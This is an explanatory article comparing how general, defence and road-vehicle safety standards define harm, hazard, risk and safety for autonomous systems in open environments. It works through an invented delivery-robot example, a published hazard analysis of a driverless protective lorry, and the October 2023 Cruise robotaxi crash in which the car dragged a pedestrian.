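# Definitions of hazard, risk and safety for autonomous systems in open environments

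## What harm, hazard, risk and safety mean in general safety standards

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from hurting people and, under some standards, from damaging property or the environment. Its core terms are harm, hazard, risk and safety. Standards bodies and defence ministries define these terms, and engineers use the definitions to decide whether a product may go into service. The definitions were developed for machines such as factory presses and piloted aircraft, which operate under human supervision in conditions that designers can largely describe beforehand.

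A self-driving car or a delivery robot acts for long stretches without supervision in an open environment, meaning one that keeps changing and whose objects, events and rules nobody can fully list in advance. Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether the established definitions of harm, hazard, risk and safety are still adequate in such environments. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the definitions, which vary more than they first appear to.

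The example is a delivery robot, a wheeled box that weighs 40 kilograms when loaded and carries groceries along city pavements at walking pace. Its operator runs a thousand of these robots. All figures for the robot and its fleet are invented.

### From harm to risk

The usual starting point is *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft other safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to the health of people, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A 40-kilogram robot moving along a pavement at shin height is a hazard even when nobody is nearby.

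A hazard causes no harm until somebody is exposed to it. Guide 51 calls that exposure a hazardous situation and defines a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard, instead defines a hazardous event as the combination of a hazard and an operational situation. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) trace how a hazard leads to harm for an automated vehicle. The possibility of hitting a pedestrian stays latent until the vehicle behaves wrongly near one, for instance by failing to slow down. If nobody manages to control the event, the pedestrian gets hurt. Similarly, a robot on the pavement might misjudge a gap and turn into the path of a man with a pushchair. If he steps aside, a hazardous event has occurred without causing harm.

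Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Guide 51 splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. It contains no formula for putting the parts together, but multiplication is the obvious choice. Suppose each robot passes close to a pedestrian 60,000 times a year, turns into the person's path once in a million passes, and the person fails to get out of the way one time in ten:

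60,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 0.006 collisions per robot per year

One fleet has six collisions a year. If nine in ten cause a bruise and one in ten causes a broken hip with lasting disability, the risk is 5.4 bruises and 0.6 broken hips a year, or three broken hips every five years.

The one-in-a-million rate of wrong turns is unreliable because it covers only the kinds of wrong turn that somebody has imagined or already seen, and on a city pavement that list is never complete. By contrast, the operator can count pedestrians and observe how often they step aside.

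Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Whether the robot is safe therefore depends on whether society accepts 0.6 broken hips a year in exchange for grocery deliveries, which cannot be determined by measuring pavements.

### What counts as harm, and who decides

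Other standards use the same structure but define the terms differently. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working as they should. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it leads to people being hurt. A robot that scrapes a parked car has therefore done harm under Guide 51 but not under this definition. If it knocks away a scaffolding prop and planks fall on someone, it has done harm under both. A revision of the part of IEC 61508 that contains the definitions is in draft (IEC, 2025).

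*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that IEC 61508 also distinguishes how much risk a safety function removes when it works from its integrity, the probability that it works under the stated conditions over a stated period. Suppose the robot has an emergency brake that would prevent 80 per cent of collisions if it never failed, but it works only 95 times in 100. It then prevents 76 per cent of collisions, and the fleet's six collisions a year fall to about 1.4. A more reliable brake could raise the share of collisions prevented to at most 80 per cent, because braking does not prevent the rest.

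The UK Ministry of Defence's standard Def Stan 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines harm and hazard slightly inconsistently. Harm means an adverse impact on people, but a hazard can also be anything with the potential to damage equipment, property or the environment. Since risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, a robot that can only scrape cars would be a hazard with no risk. The Ministry seems to accept this, because its separate definition of "risk to life" excludes damage to assets or the environment where nobody is harmed.

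The American counterpart, MIL-STD-882E, instead uses mishap as its central term. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines a mishap as an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A death and a loss of 10 million dollars both fall into the top severity category, "Catastrophic". The current edition is the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which amends the 2012 text.

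ISO 31000, a standard for risk management of every kind, has the widest definition of risk, which Nolte and colleagues report as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This definition doesn't require harm, so late groceries and a bad newspaper story about the robots both count as risks. Engineers get their narrower definition by treating the uncertainty as a probability and the effect as harm of some severity.

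| Document | What counts as harm | What safety means | Who judges the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 (ISO/IEC) | Harm to people, property or the environment | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Drafters of standards or manufacturers, guided by society's values |
| IEC 61508 (*IEC61508 Guide*) | Harm to people, directly or by way of property or the environment | Freedom from unacceptable risk | Depends on acceptance criteria, which an annex calls for |
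| Def Stan 00-056 (UK Ministry of Defence) | Harm to people only | Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm | An accountable person |
| MIL-STD-882E (US Department of Defense) | Harm to people, equipment, property or the environment | Freedom from conditions that can cause any of these | A designated acceptance authority |

According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, who assesses the risk depends on the product. For some products, the committee drafting the standard does so for "specific and known hazards". For others, the manufacturer has to identify and assess the hazards, and Guide 51 mentions ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, as a basis for doing this. A new kind of robot on a public pavement almost necessarily belongs in the second group, because no committee yet has a settled list of what can go wrong.

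### Absolute and relative safety

The American entry is the only one in the table that uses neither "tolerable" nor "unacceptable". Read literally, it makes the delivery robot unsafe as long as the robot has mass and moves. However, the same document defines *system* safety as the use of engineering and management to achieve acceptable risk within limits of effectiveness, time and cost, and the Department's engineers are meant to work that way.

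Nolte and colleagues distinguish an absolute notion of safety, which assumes that there is no risk of any kind, from a relative notion, which includes some criterion for how much risk is tolerable. Dictionaries lean towards the absolute notion, and Nolte and colleagues suspect that the general public does too. Standards writers have mostly used the relative one for decades. In the first edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a 1986 guide.

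The present edition says the public wrongly takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards, whereas for ISO/IEC it means protection from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. It recommends that manufacturers avoid the word and write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The correction is fair, but it makes safety depend on which hazards have been recognized. Engineers may have recognized nearly all the hazards in a factory, but they could miss many on a pavement, where a robot might meet this description of "safe" even though its designers had overlooked a hazard.

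Still, absolute safety is impractical as a requirement for a machine that has to move among people. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee every scenario in a practically open world, and that a vehicle cautious enough to compensate would lose the mobility people wanted from it. For example, a robot that stopped whenever someone came within five metres could not get down a shopping street. Under the relative definition, however, whether a system is "safe" depends on the criterion someone chose.

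### Rules for accepting a risk

In Britain the criterion is usually ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The defence standard takes it from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, and it divides risks into three bands. If a risk is intolerable, the people responsible must reduce it whatever the cost. If it is broadly acceptable, following current codes and good practice is enough. A risk between these two bands is tolerable only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* makes this a routine step in which assessors compare each estimated risk with the tolerability criteria and decide whether it needs more reduction.

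Suppose the robots fall in the middle band. A better side sensor would halve collisions over a five-year life, preventing 1.5 broken hips and 13.5 bruises across the fleet. If a broken hip is valued at £150,000 and a bruise at £500, the benefit is about £232,000. At £200 a robot, the sensor costs £200,000, so the operator has to fit it. At £400 a robot, it costs more than the benefit, but hardly *grossly* more, so the operator would probably still have to fit it. The operator may decline to pay an attendant £30,000 a year to walk beside each robot, because that would cost £150 million over the five years, more than three hundred times the value of all the injuries it could prevent.

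All of this assumes that the operator knows what risk it is reducing. Australian law is more explicit about this. *Safety Risk Management Process*, from DASA, the country's defence aviation safety authority, sets out the statutory factors that determine what is reasonably practicable. One is what the person concerned "knows, or ought reasonably to know" about the hazard and the ways of removing it. This covers hazards the operator overlooked through carelessness, but it doesn't clearly cover a hazard that nobody could have been expected to think of.

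The US Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The authority must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Assessors first give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and a matrix converts the pair into High, Serious, Medium or Low. A broken hip with lasting disability is "Critical", the second-highest severity category. The injury is unlikely but possible in the life of a single robot, which makes its probability "Remote" and the risk Medium, but it will happen several times across the fleet, which makes its probability "Occasional" and the risk Serious. The difference matters because a representative of the users must formally agree before the authority accepts a Serious risk. Programmes must record the numbers behind their labels, which limits their freedom to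 choose convenient ones.

The Department does not rely on this method alone for software, because past data cannot supply the probability that a single software function will fail. Assessors instead combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The top control category is "Autonomous", which covers software whose mistakes no one can catch in time. The robot's steering would fall into this category, and with a Critical severity it would require the strictest set of tasks: analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. This second matrix determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software, and the Department states that it is not an assessment of risk.

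Britain's armed forces have a similar chain of responsibility. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), commanders and managers must refer any risk above the level they may accept to someone more senior. Such arrangements suit an organisation whose own people bear most of the risk. A passer-by, such as the man with the pushchair, is outside the chain of command. American assessors must consider harm to the public when they identify hazards, but the representative who has to agree represents the users.

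A third kind of criterion compares the machine with a human doing the same work. Salem and colleagues explain why this comparison comes naturally to the car industry. As long as a driver could overrule an assistance system, the driver's abilities served as a stand-in for the accepted level of risk. Without a driver, that stand-in is gone and nobody has agreed on a replacement; a 2022 EU regulation leaves it to the manufacturer to define the criteria. One popular candidate is a positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than comparable human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a comparable baseline is hard to establish, and the choice of baseline can decide the result for the robot fleet. If couriers on foot would cause one collision a year over the same deliveries and couriers on bicycles would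 cause twenty, the fleet's six are much worse than the first baseline and much better than the second. UN and EU rules use a more demanding baseline than the average driver, namely a vehicle driven by a competent and careful person.

### Design limits, fallback and the safety case

Any of these judgements holds only for the conditions that the assessors considered. For automated vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain. Koopman and Widen quote ISO 21448, another road-vehicle standard, which defines it as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". The robot's domain might be dry pavements at least a metre and a half wide, in daylight, in districts that the operator has mapped.

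The fallback is what a system does to reduce risk when it fails or is outside those conditions. For example, the robot could stop beside a wall and call a remote operator. Whether stopping reduces the risk depends on where the robot stops, because stopping halfway across a road replaces one danger with another.

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The robot's safety case would contain the collision estimate, the tests behind the one-in-a-million figure and the reasons for thinking the remaining risk tolerable. It would also specify dry pavements as the environment, so somebody has to notice when it starts to snow. Koopman and Widen observe that in older systems this was often left to the judgement of a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed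 to stay out of extreme weather.

They list this as one of four jobs that a human operator used to do: coping with the unforeseen, staying within limits, getting along with others, and obeying the law. The established definitions largely assume that these jobs are being done.

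## How three road-vehicle standards define the terms: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

The car industry wrote its main safety standard for vehicles whose driver did all four of these jobs. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is a series first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Two later standards build on its vocabulary. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that endanger people even though nothing in them has broken, and UL 4600, an American standard, covers autonomous vehicles as complete systems.

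### Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

Koopman and Widen present the definitions in ISO 26262 as a chain. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", but the definition does not specify who judges. Risk has its usual meaning, except that harm includes only physical injury to people or damage to their health, so property damage alone does not count.

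ISO 26262 has an unusual definition of hazard. Guide 51 counts any potential source of harm, whereas ISO 26262 counts only one "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the item. An item is a system or set of systems that carries out a function of the vehicle, such as braking. For a self-driving car, Koopman and Widen take the item to be the whole vehicle plus the infrastructure that supports it on the road, though they note that other readings are possible. Malfunctioning behaviour is either a failure of the item or behaviour that departs from what its designers intended. A note in the standard, reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, restricts this definition of hazard to the ISO 26262 series and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general one.

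Under this definition, a system that does exactly what its designers intended cannot be a hazard, even if it harms the people around it. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that the older ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe. This assumption causes few problems for a power-steering unit, because everybody agrees on what steering should do. But for a self-driving car, a large part of the safety problem is deciding what the car should do, for instance when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

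Koopman and Widen also describe how companies tend to apply the definitions. Engineers list the hazards, assess each one, reduce any unreasonable risk, and then treat the car as safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks or check how unrelated hazards might combine. Once the car goes into series production, everyone presumes it is safe. A defect found later counts as a development or manufacturing fault and may lead to a recall.

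### How the integrity levels work

Under ISO 26262, engineers combine a hazard with an operational situation, such as driving in dense motorway traffic, and grade the resulting hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. These grades determine how much work the hazard requires. Severity runs from S0, where nobody is injured, to S3, where injuries are life-threatening or fatal. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and is highest for the most common situations. Controllability runs from C0, where the driver or other people involved can generally prevent the harm, to C3, where they usually can't.

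Together the grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the levels in a lookup table, which can be reproduced by adding the grades. If none is zero, a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with a lower total or any zero grade are labelled QM, for quality management, which means the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Engineers then assign the level to a safety goal, such as preventing unintended acceleration, and it determines which of the standard's requirements they have to meet.

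Salem and colleagues object that ISO 26262 does not state the reasoning behind its levels. The standard contains no explicit acceptance criterion and no figure for how much a measure must reduce the risk. Readers have to trust that meeting every level D requirement makes a level D risk reasonable. The levels also combine the risk that a measure removes when it works with the probability that it works, which IEC 61508 treats separately. A brake built to level D could be extremely dependable and still prevent too few collisions. Salem and colleagues accept that the method has worked for existing driver assistance systems.

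### Full braking with a driver and without one

Manufacturers normally keep their hazard analyses confidential, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete one, made under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The vehicle is a German lorry that protects road workers on motorway hard shoulders by following their vehicle at a distance of about 90 metres. On the hard shoulder, the lorry drives itself at up to 12 km/h with nobody aboard. A human drives it to and from the site at up to 90 km/h, so the analysis covers both driverless and human-driven operation.

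Suppose a fault applies the lorry's brakes fully while the human is driving in a convoy, and the vehicle behind runs into it. Stolte and colleagues grade severity S2. They expect severe injuries but not the worst, because people in the following vehicle wear seat belts and brake by instinct. Exposure is E4 because every job involves such a drive. Controllability is C3 because tailgating is common on German motorways. They assume a gap of 35 metres and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, in which a vehicle at 90 km/h covers 37.5 metres, so the gap is too short even if both vehicles brake equally hard. The grades add up to 9, which gives level C. If the anti-lock function also fails, the wheels lock, nobody can steer the lorry, and it may hit a tree or another vehicle at high speed. This raises severity to S3 and the level to D.

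The same fault looks harmless when the lorry drives itself. Stolte and colleagues rate it "No Hazard" on the hard shoulder, because the lorry just stops with its warning device on. The worst place for it to stop is a slip lane where traffic joins or leaves the motorway. They expect a rear-end collision there to cause severe injuries (S2), and the lorry passes such lanes on every job (E4). But drivers leaving the motorway are already braking and those joining it are not yet going fast, so Stolte and colleagues grade controllability C0, which makes the overall rating QM.

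Unintended full braking became harmless because the lorry had slowed to a jogging pace and kept out of the traffic lanes, so the result does not show that the lorry is safer without its driver. The driver could do nothing about full braking, and the C3 grade described the people behind. Unintended acceleration is a better test of what the driver contributes. At convoy speed it could cause life-threatening injuries (S3), and the exposure is again E4, but Stolte and colleagues grade its controllability C0 because a heavy lorry gathers speed slowly and its driver has time to brake. That grade alone lowers the event to QM, which requires only ordinary quality procedures. They did not consider the same fault at the same speed with the cab empty. If nobody else can stop the lorry, controllability becomes C3, the total becomes 10, and the fault needs level D.

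For vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, where the system does all the driving and handles its own fallback, Stolte and colleagues expect controllability to be very low if there are passengers, because passengers have no means of taking over. If almost every hazard is rated C3, the controllability rating no longer distinguishes between hazards, and any hazard that could severely injure someone in everyday traffic is rated ASIL C or D.

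Because the lorry has no passengers, controllability depends on whoever happens to be nearby. This leads to an oddly low rating for obstacle detection, one of the lorry's most important functions. Stolte and colleagues consider a case where the lorry fails to stop for someone standing behind a broken-down car on the hard shoulder. They expect severe but not fatal injuries (S2) in a fairly rare situation (E2), and the person can easily step aside because the lorry is slow (C1). The total is 5, so obstacle detection gets only QM. The lorry's makers are in effect relying on the person to avoid the collision, without that person knowing it. That is defensible for an alert adult who hears the lorry coming, but much less so for a motorist who is hurt, or who is crouching over a wheel beside loud traffic.

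The project's design also relied on other drivers' ability to react. At first, keeping the lorry from crossing the line into the traffic lane was a level D goal, which placed heavy demands on the cameras, control logic and steering. The engineers then limited the steering angle so that a straying lorry drifts sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, slowly enough for drivers behind to brake or swerve. This lowered the goal of staying behind the line to level B, and only the steering limit had to meet level D. This is sensible engineering, and it lets the makers build most of the system to a lower standard because they can expect other drivers to avoid the lorry.

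The severity and controllability grades rest entirely on expert judgement, though a few of the exposure grades draw on investigations, for example of how often vehicles make emergency stops on hard shoulders. The grades are also not quite consistent. In most entries where a car hits the stray lorry at high relative speed, the severity is S3, but where the cause is a display showing the wrong operating mode, it is S2. With S3, the display would have needed level B instead of A. Stolte and colleagues say that it took several rounds to reach a consistent result, and they warn that experts working without better tools may miss scenarios. Their system was a slow lorry that follows another vehicle along a hard shoulder. The project originally planned to let it use the right-hand lane to get round obstacles, but dropped that as too challenging for its resources.

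### What ISO 21448 adds: hazards with nothing broken

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It keeps ISO 26262's definitions of harm, risk and unreasonable risk but changes two phrases in the definition of hazard, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". ISO 21448 therefore defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, so a hazard can exist even when nothing has failed.

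ISO's example is again unwanted braking. A car with automatic emergency braking is travelling on a highway when the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Every component is working, but the system's perception is not accurate enough to tell the two apart in those circumstances. This weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it, which might include a bend in the road and a low sun, are the triggering condition. On another stretch of road the weakness would have no effect, and a more accurate system would pass the same sign without braking.

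A functional insufficiency can be a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or the available computing power, or a gap in the specification. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the vehicle cannot handle because the specification omits it. Such a vehicle may still match its specification exactly.

The older definition arguably already covered the misread sign. No designer intended the car to brake for it, so the braking is unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent", which is part of how ISO 26262 defines a malfunction. Stolte and colleagues considered the old definitions of hazard and malfunctioning behaviour applicable to automated driving. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults built in by design or programming. It argues for a separate standard because the remedies differ. Methods for catching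 coding errors and worn-out components do not help a team work out how far a camera needs to see. The division is partly for convenience, and it requires engineers to sort dangers by cause. For example, a hacked car falls under ISO/SAE 21434, and eye damage from a lidar (laser scanner) beam falls under a standard for lasers.

In a more elaborate example, a car steers itself along a highway while its driver supervises and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm requires several things to go wrong in the same scenario: a triggering condition makes the car misperceive the road and take a wrong path, the inattentive driver does not correct it, and another triggering condition, such as glare, keeps the camera from detecting the inattention. ISO 21448 classes the driver's lapse as indirect misuse because it contributes to the harm but does not make the car take the wrong path.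 Direct misuse can itself set off the dangerous behaviour, as when someone activates a highway function in town and the car does not react to a stop sign.

If there is no driver to correct the car's wrong path, one insufficiency and one triggering condition are enough to cause a harmful event, unless the system corrects its own mistake or other road users get out of the way.

### Shrinking the unknown before release

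ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The most important are the hazardous scenarios that developers don't know about. Developers look for these through analysis, simulation, track testing and long drives on public roads. After finding one, they can improve the system, restrict where or how it operates, or have it hand over control to someone else, until the scenario is no longer hazardous. Koopman and Widen describe the method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

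Developers can't count scenarios they don't know about, so they need an indirect way to decide when to stop testing. Under ISO 21448, they specify an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres, which they might derive from traffic statistics. They then set a validation target, a test result that would justify claiming the vehicle meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion is one accident per million kilometres. If accidents occur at random and at a constant rate, about three million kilometres without one would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit. Such a test covers both known and unknown hazards without anyone having to identify them, but its result holds only for roads, weather and software like those in the test.

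Some of the guidance on criteria still assumes a driver. ISO suggests that developers could judge an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system by comparing it with a gust of side wind, which experience shows drivers can control. The comparison is useless for a car with no one at the wheel. Salem and colleagues point out that although ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria, it mostly refers readers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so the difficulty with controllability applies there too.

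ISO 21448 allows for repeated improvement and, unlike its 2019 forerunner, has a clause on the period after release. Koopman and Widen's main objection is that its method still relies on developers finding enough of the hazardous scenarios before release to make the remaining risk reasonable. That may be impossible if much of the risk comes from a very large number of very rare hazards.

### UL 4600: the whole vehicle and its safety case

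UL 4600 differs most from ISO 26262 in which outcomes it counts and how it adds them up. According to Koopman and Widen, it defines risk in terms of loss, which means any substantive adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and the injury or death of animals or people. For example, a robotaxi killing a dog is a loss under UL 4600 but does not count as harm under ISO 26262.

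A vehicle is safe under UL 4600 if the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable "at the item level". Judging hazards one at a time can hide a large total. Suppose a vehicle has 200 hazards, each reduced to one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. Each risk looks small, but together they cause a serious injury every 500,000 kilometres. UL 4600 highly recommends, but does not require, adding up the risks for the whole item. Salem and colleagues quote a related passage on calculating the probability of an incident, which calls for both the probability and the confidence in it "for entire causal chain". For the car that brakes at a sign, that would include how often the system misreads signs, how often another vehicle is following too closely, and how sure the engineers are of each number.

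UL 4600 defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case, and defines "safe" by reference to the same document. The developer normally writes the safety case, and so both sets the standard and argues that the vehicle meets it. One company might aim to do better than the average human driver, while another might use a careful and competent driver as its benchmark. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives the writers of the safety case latitude. UL 4600 limits that latitude somewhat by requiring the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and by providing long lists of prompts about things the writers might have overlooked, including unusual features of the operating conditions.

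If a safety case states that the developer accepts one serious injury per 500,000 kilometres, a regulator or rival engineer who reads it can at least object that this is too many. ISO 26262 also contains a judgement about acceptable risk, but that judgement is built into a lookup table, where it is hard to dispute. Letting developers set their own limit can still look like letting them assess themselves, and much depends on whether anyone outside the company can read the safety case.

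UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking after release that the risk is reasonable, whereas under ISO 26262 a released vehicle counts as safe until a defect comes to light. Developers may expect the risk to be reasonable when the vehicle goes on sale, but that expectation can be quite uncertain. They check it with Safety Performance Indicators, which are measurements from vehicles in service, and feed the results back into engineering. If the safety case claims that the car brakes hard for no reason at most once in 100,000 kilometres, but the fleet's records show that it does so once in 20,000, the claim is false and part of the safety argument no longer holds, even if no rear-end collision has occurred yet.

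UL 4600 takes its definition of a safety case from the British defence standard, including the restriction to a given environment. The prompts in UL 4600 encourage developers to think carefully about that environment, but developers must still be able to describe it to apply the definition.

| | ISO 26262 (2018) | ISO 21448 (2022) | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of hazard | Malfunctioning behaviour of the item | Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle; the standard deals with functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Any potentially relevant hazard |
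| Kinds of harm | Injury to people or damage to their health | Same as ISO 26262 | Harm to people or animals, damage to property or the environment |
| Unit at which risk is judged | Each hazardous event | Mostly as in ISO 26262, with acceptance criteria for the risk that remains | The whole item |
| Who sets acceptability | Society's "moral concepts" in principle; in practice the criterion is implicit in the integrity levels | The developer, through acceptance criteria | The authors of the safety case |
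| Treatment of the unknown | Assumes that the intended function is safe | Shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios before release, then monitor | Expect some to remain at release; use performance indicators and field feedback |

### Newer documents and drafts

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. A new edition is being developed, and the comment period on a working draft of its vocabulary closed in March 2026. ISO's scope for the project still refers to "malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related E/E systems", so the restriction on causes appears to be staying. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition.

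The main addition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, which replaces a 2020 technical report. Salem and colleagues list that report among the documents that define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and the new specification uses the same phrase in its guidance on acceptance criteria. The main changes are to what developers have to do. The specification contains formal requirements, including a section on defining risk acceptance criteria, and one of its worked solutions is a quantitative risk balance. It also covers the safety case, field monitoring and the safety of artificial intelligence.

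ISO also extended the document to cover assumptions and requirements outside the driving system, such as user training, instructions for first responders and how a robotaxi company organises its service. The operator therefore takes over some of the driver's former tasks.

In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA welcomes the specification as filling a gap for Levels 3 and 4, where responsibility passes partly or wholly from the driver to the system. It notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were "originally developed with human-driven vehicles in mind", although ISO 21448 now covers these levels too. The specification may soon change. ISO published it in April 2025, marked it for revision that December, and already has a working draft of a second edition, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*.

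## An unforeseen hazard: the Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, stopped and then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The crash is a good test of the definitions because investigators found nothing broken in the car and some Cruise employees considered the circumstances too bizarre to plan for.

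Most of the evidence comes from the company. Cruise (2024) gave its regulators a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with them, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and the published version is heavily redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, says that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from both documents and draws harsher conclusions from largely the same figures.

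### From the green light to the first impact

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds before throwing her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver fled.

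The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her. They come from Exponent, and Koopman read the first two speeds off a graph.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
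| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other, and the robotaxi kept accelerating. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi finally braked because the software detected something occupying the road ahead.

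Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented the second impact if the software had requested it at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which is when the woman landed in the lane. The robotaxi would therefore have had to react instantly to her landing, but starting to brake when the Nissan hit her would have left about two seconds to spare. That margin is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

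Exponent's argument about human drivers is more convincing. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds. The total of at least 3.1 seconds exceeds the 2.9 seconds available, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the industry promotes robotaxis for their sensors and superhuman reactions. He also points out that this robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane.

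### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the robotaxi's software estimated where the car had been hit and how serious the impact was, then chose a response. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and to pull over after what the software classified as a less serious side collision. Cruise intended pulling over to put the car in a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

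The software located the impact by checking where it had last tracked nearby objects. Just before the collision, the woman was so close to the car that its lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the impact as a side collision. It had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this point because it treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

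The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end. But its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot. The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them.

The car could have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. According to Luu, whose notes summarise the Quinn Emanuel report, it stopped early because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. This error spared her worse injuries. Remote staff in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

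### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless units. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the defect made the car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. Cruise says the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated software. The update changed only collision detection, not the planning software, which had not accounted for the possibility that the Nissan might hit the woman.

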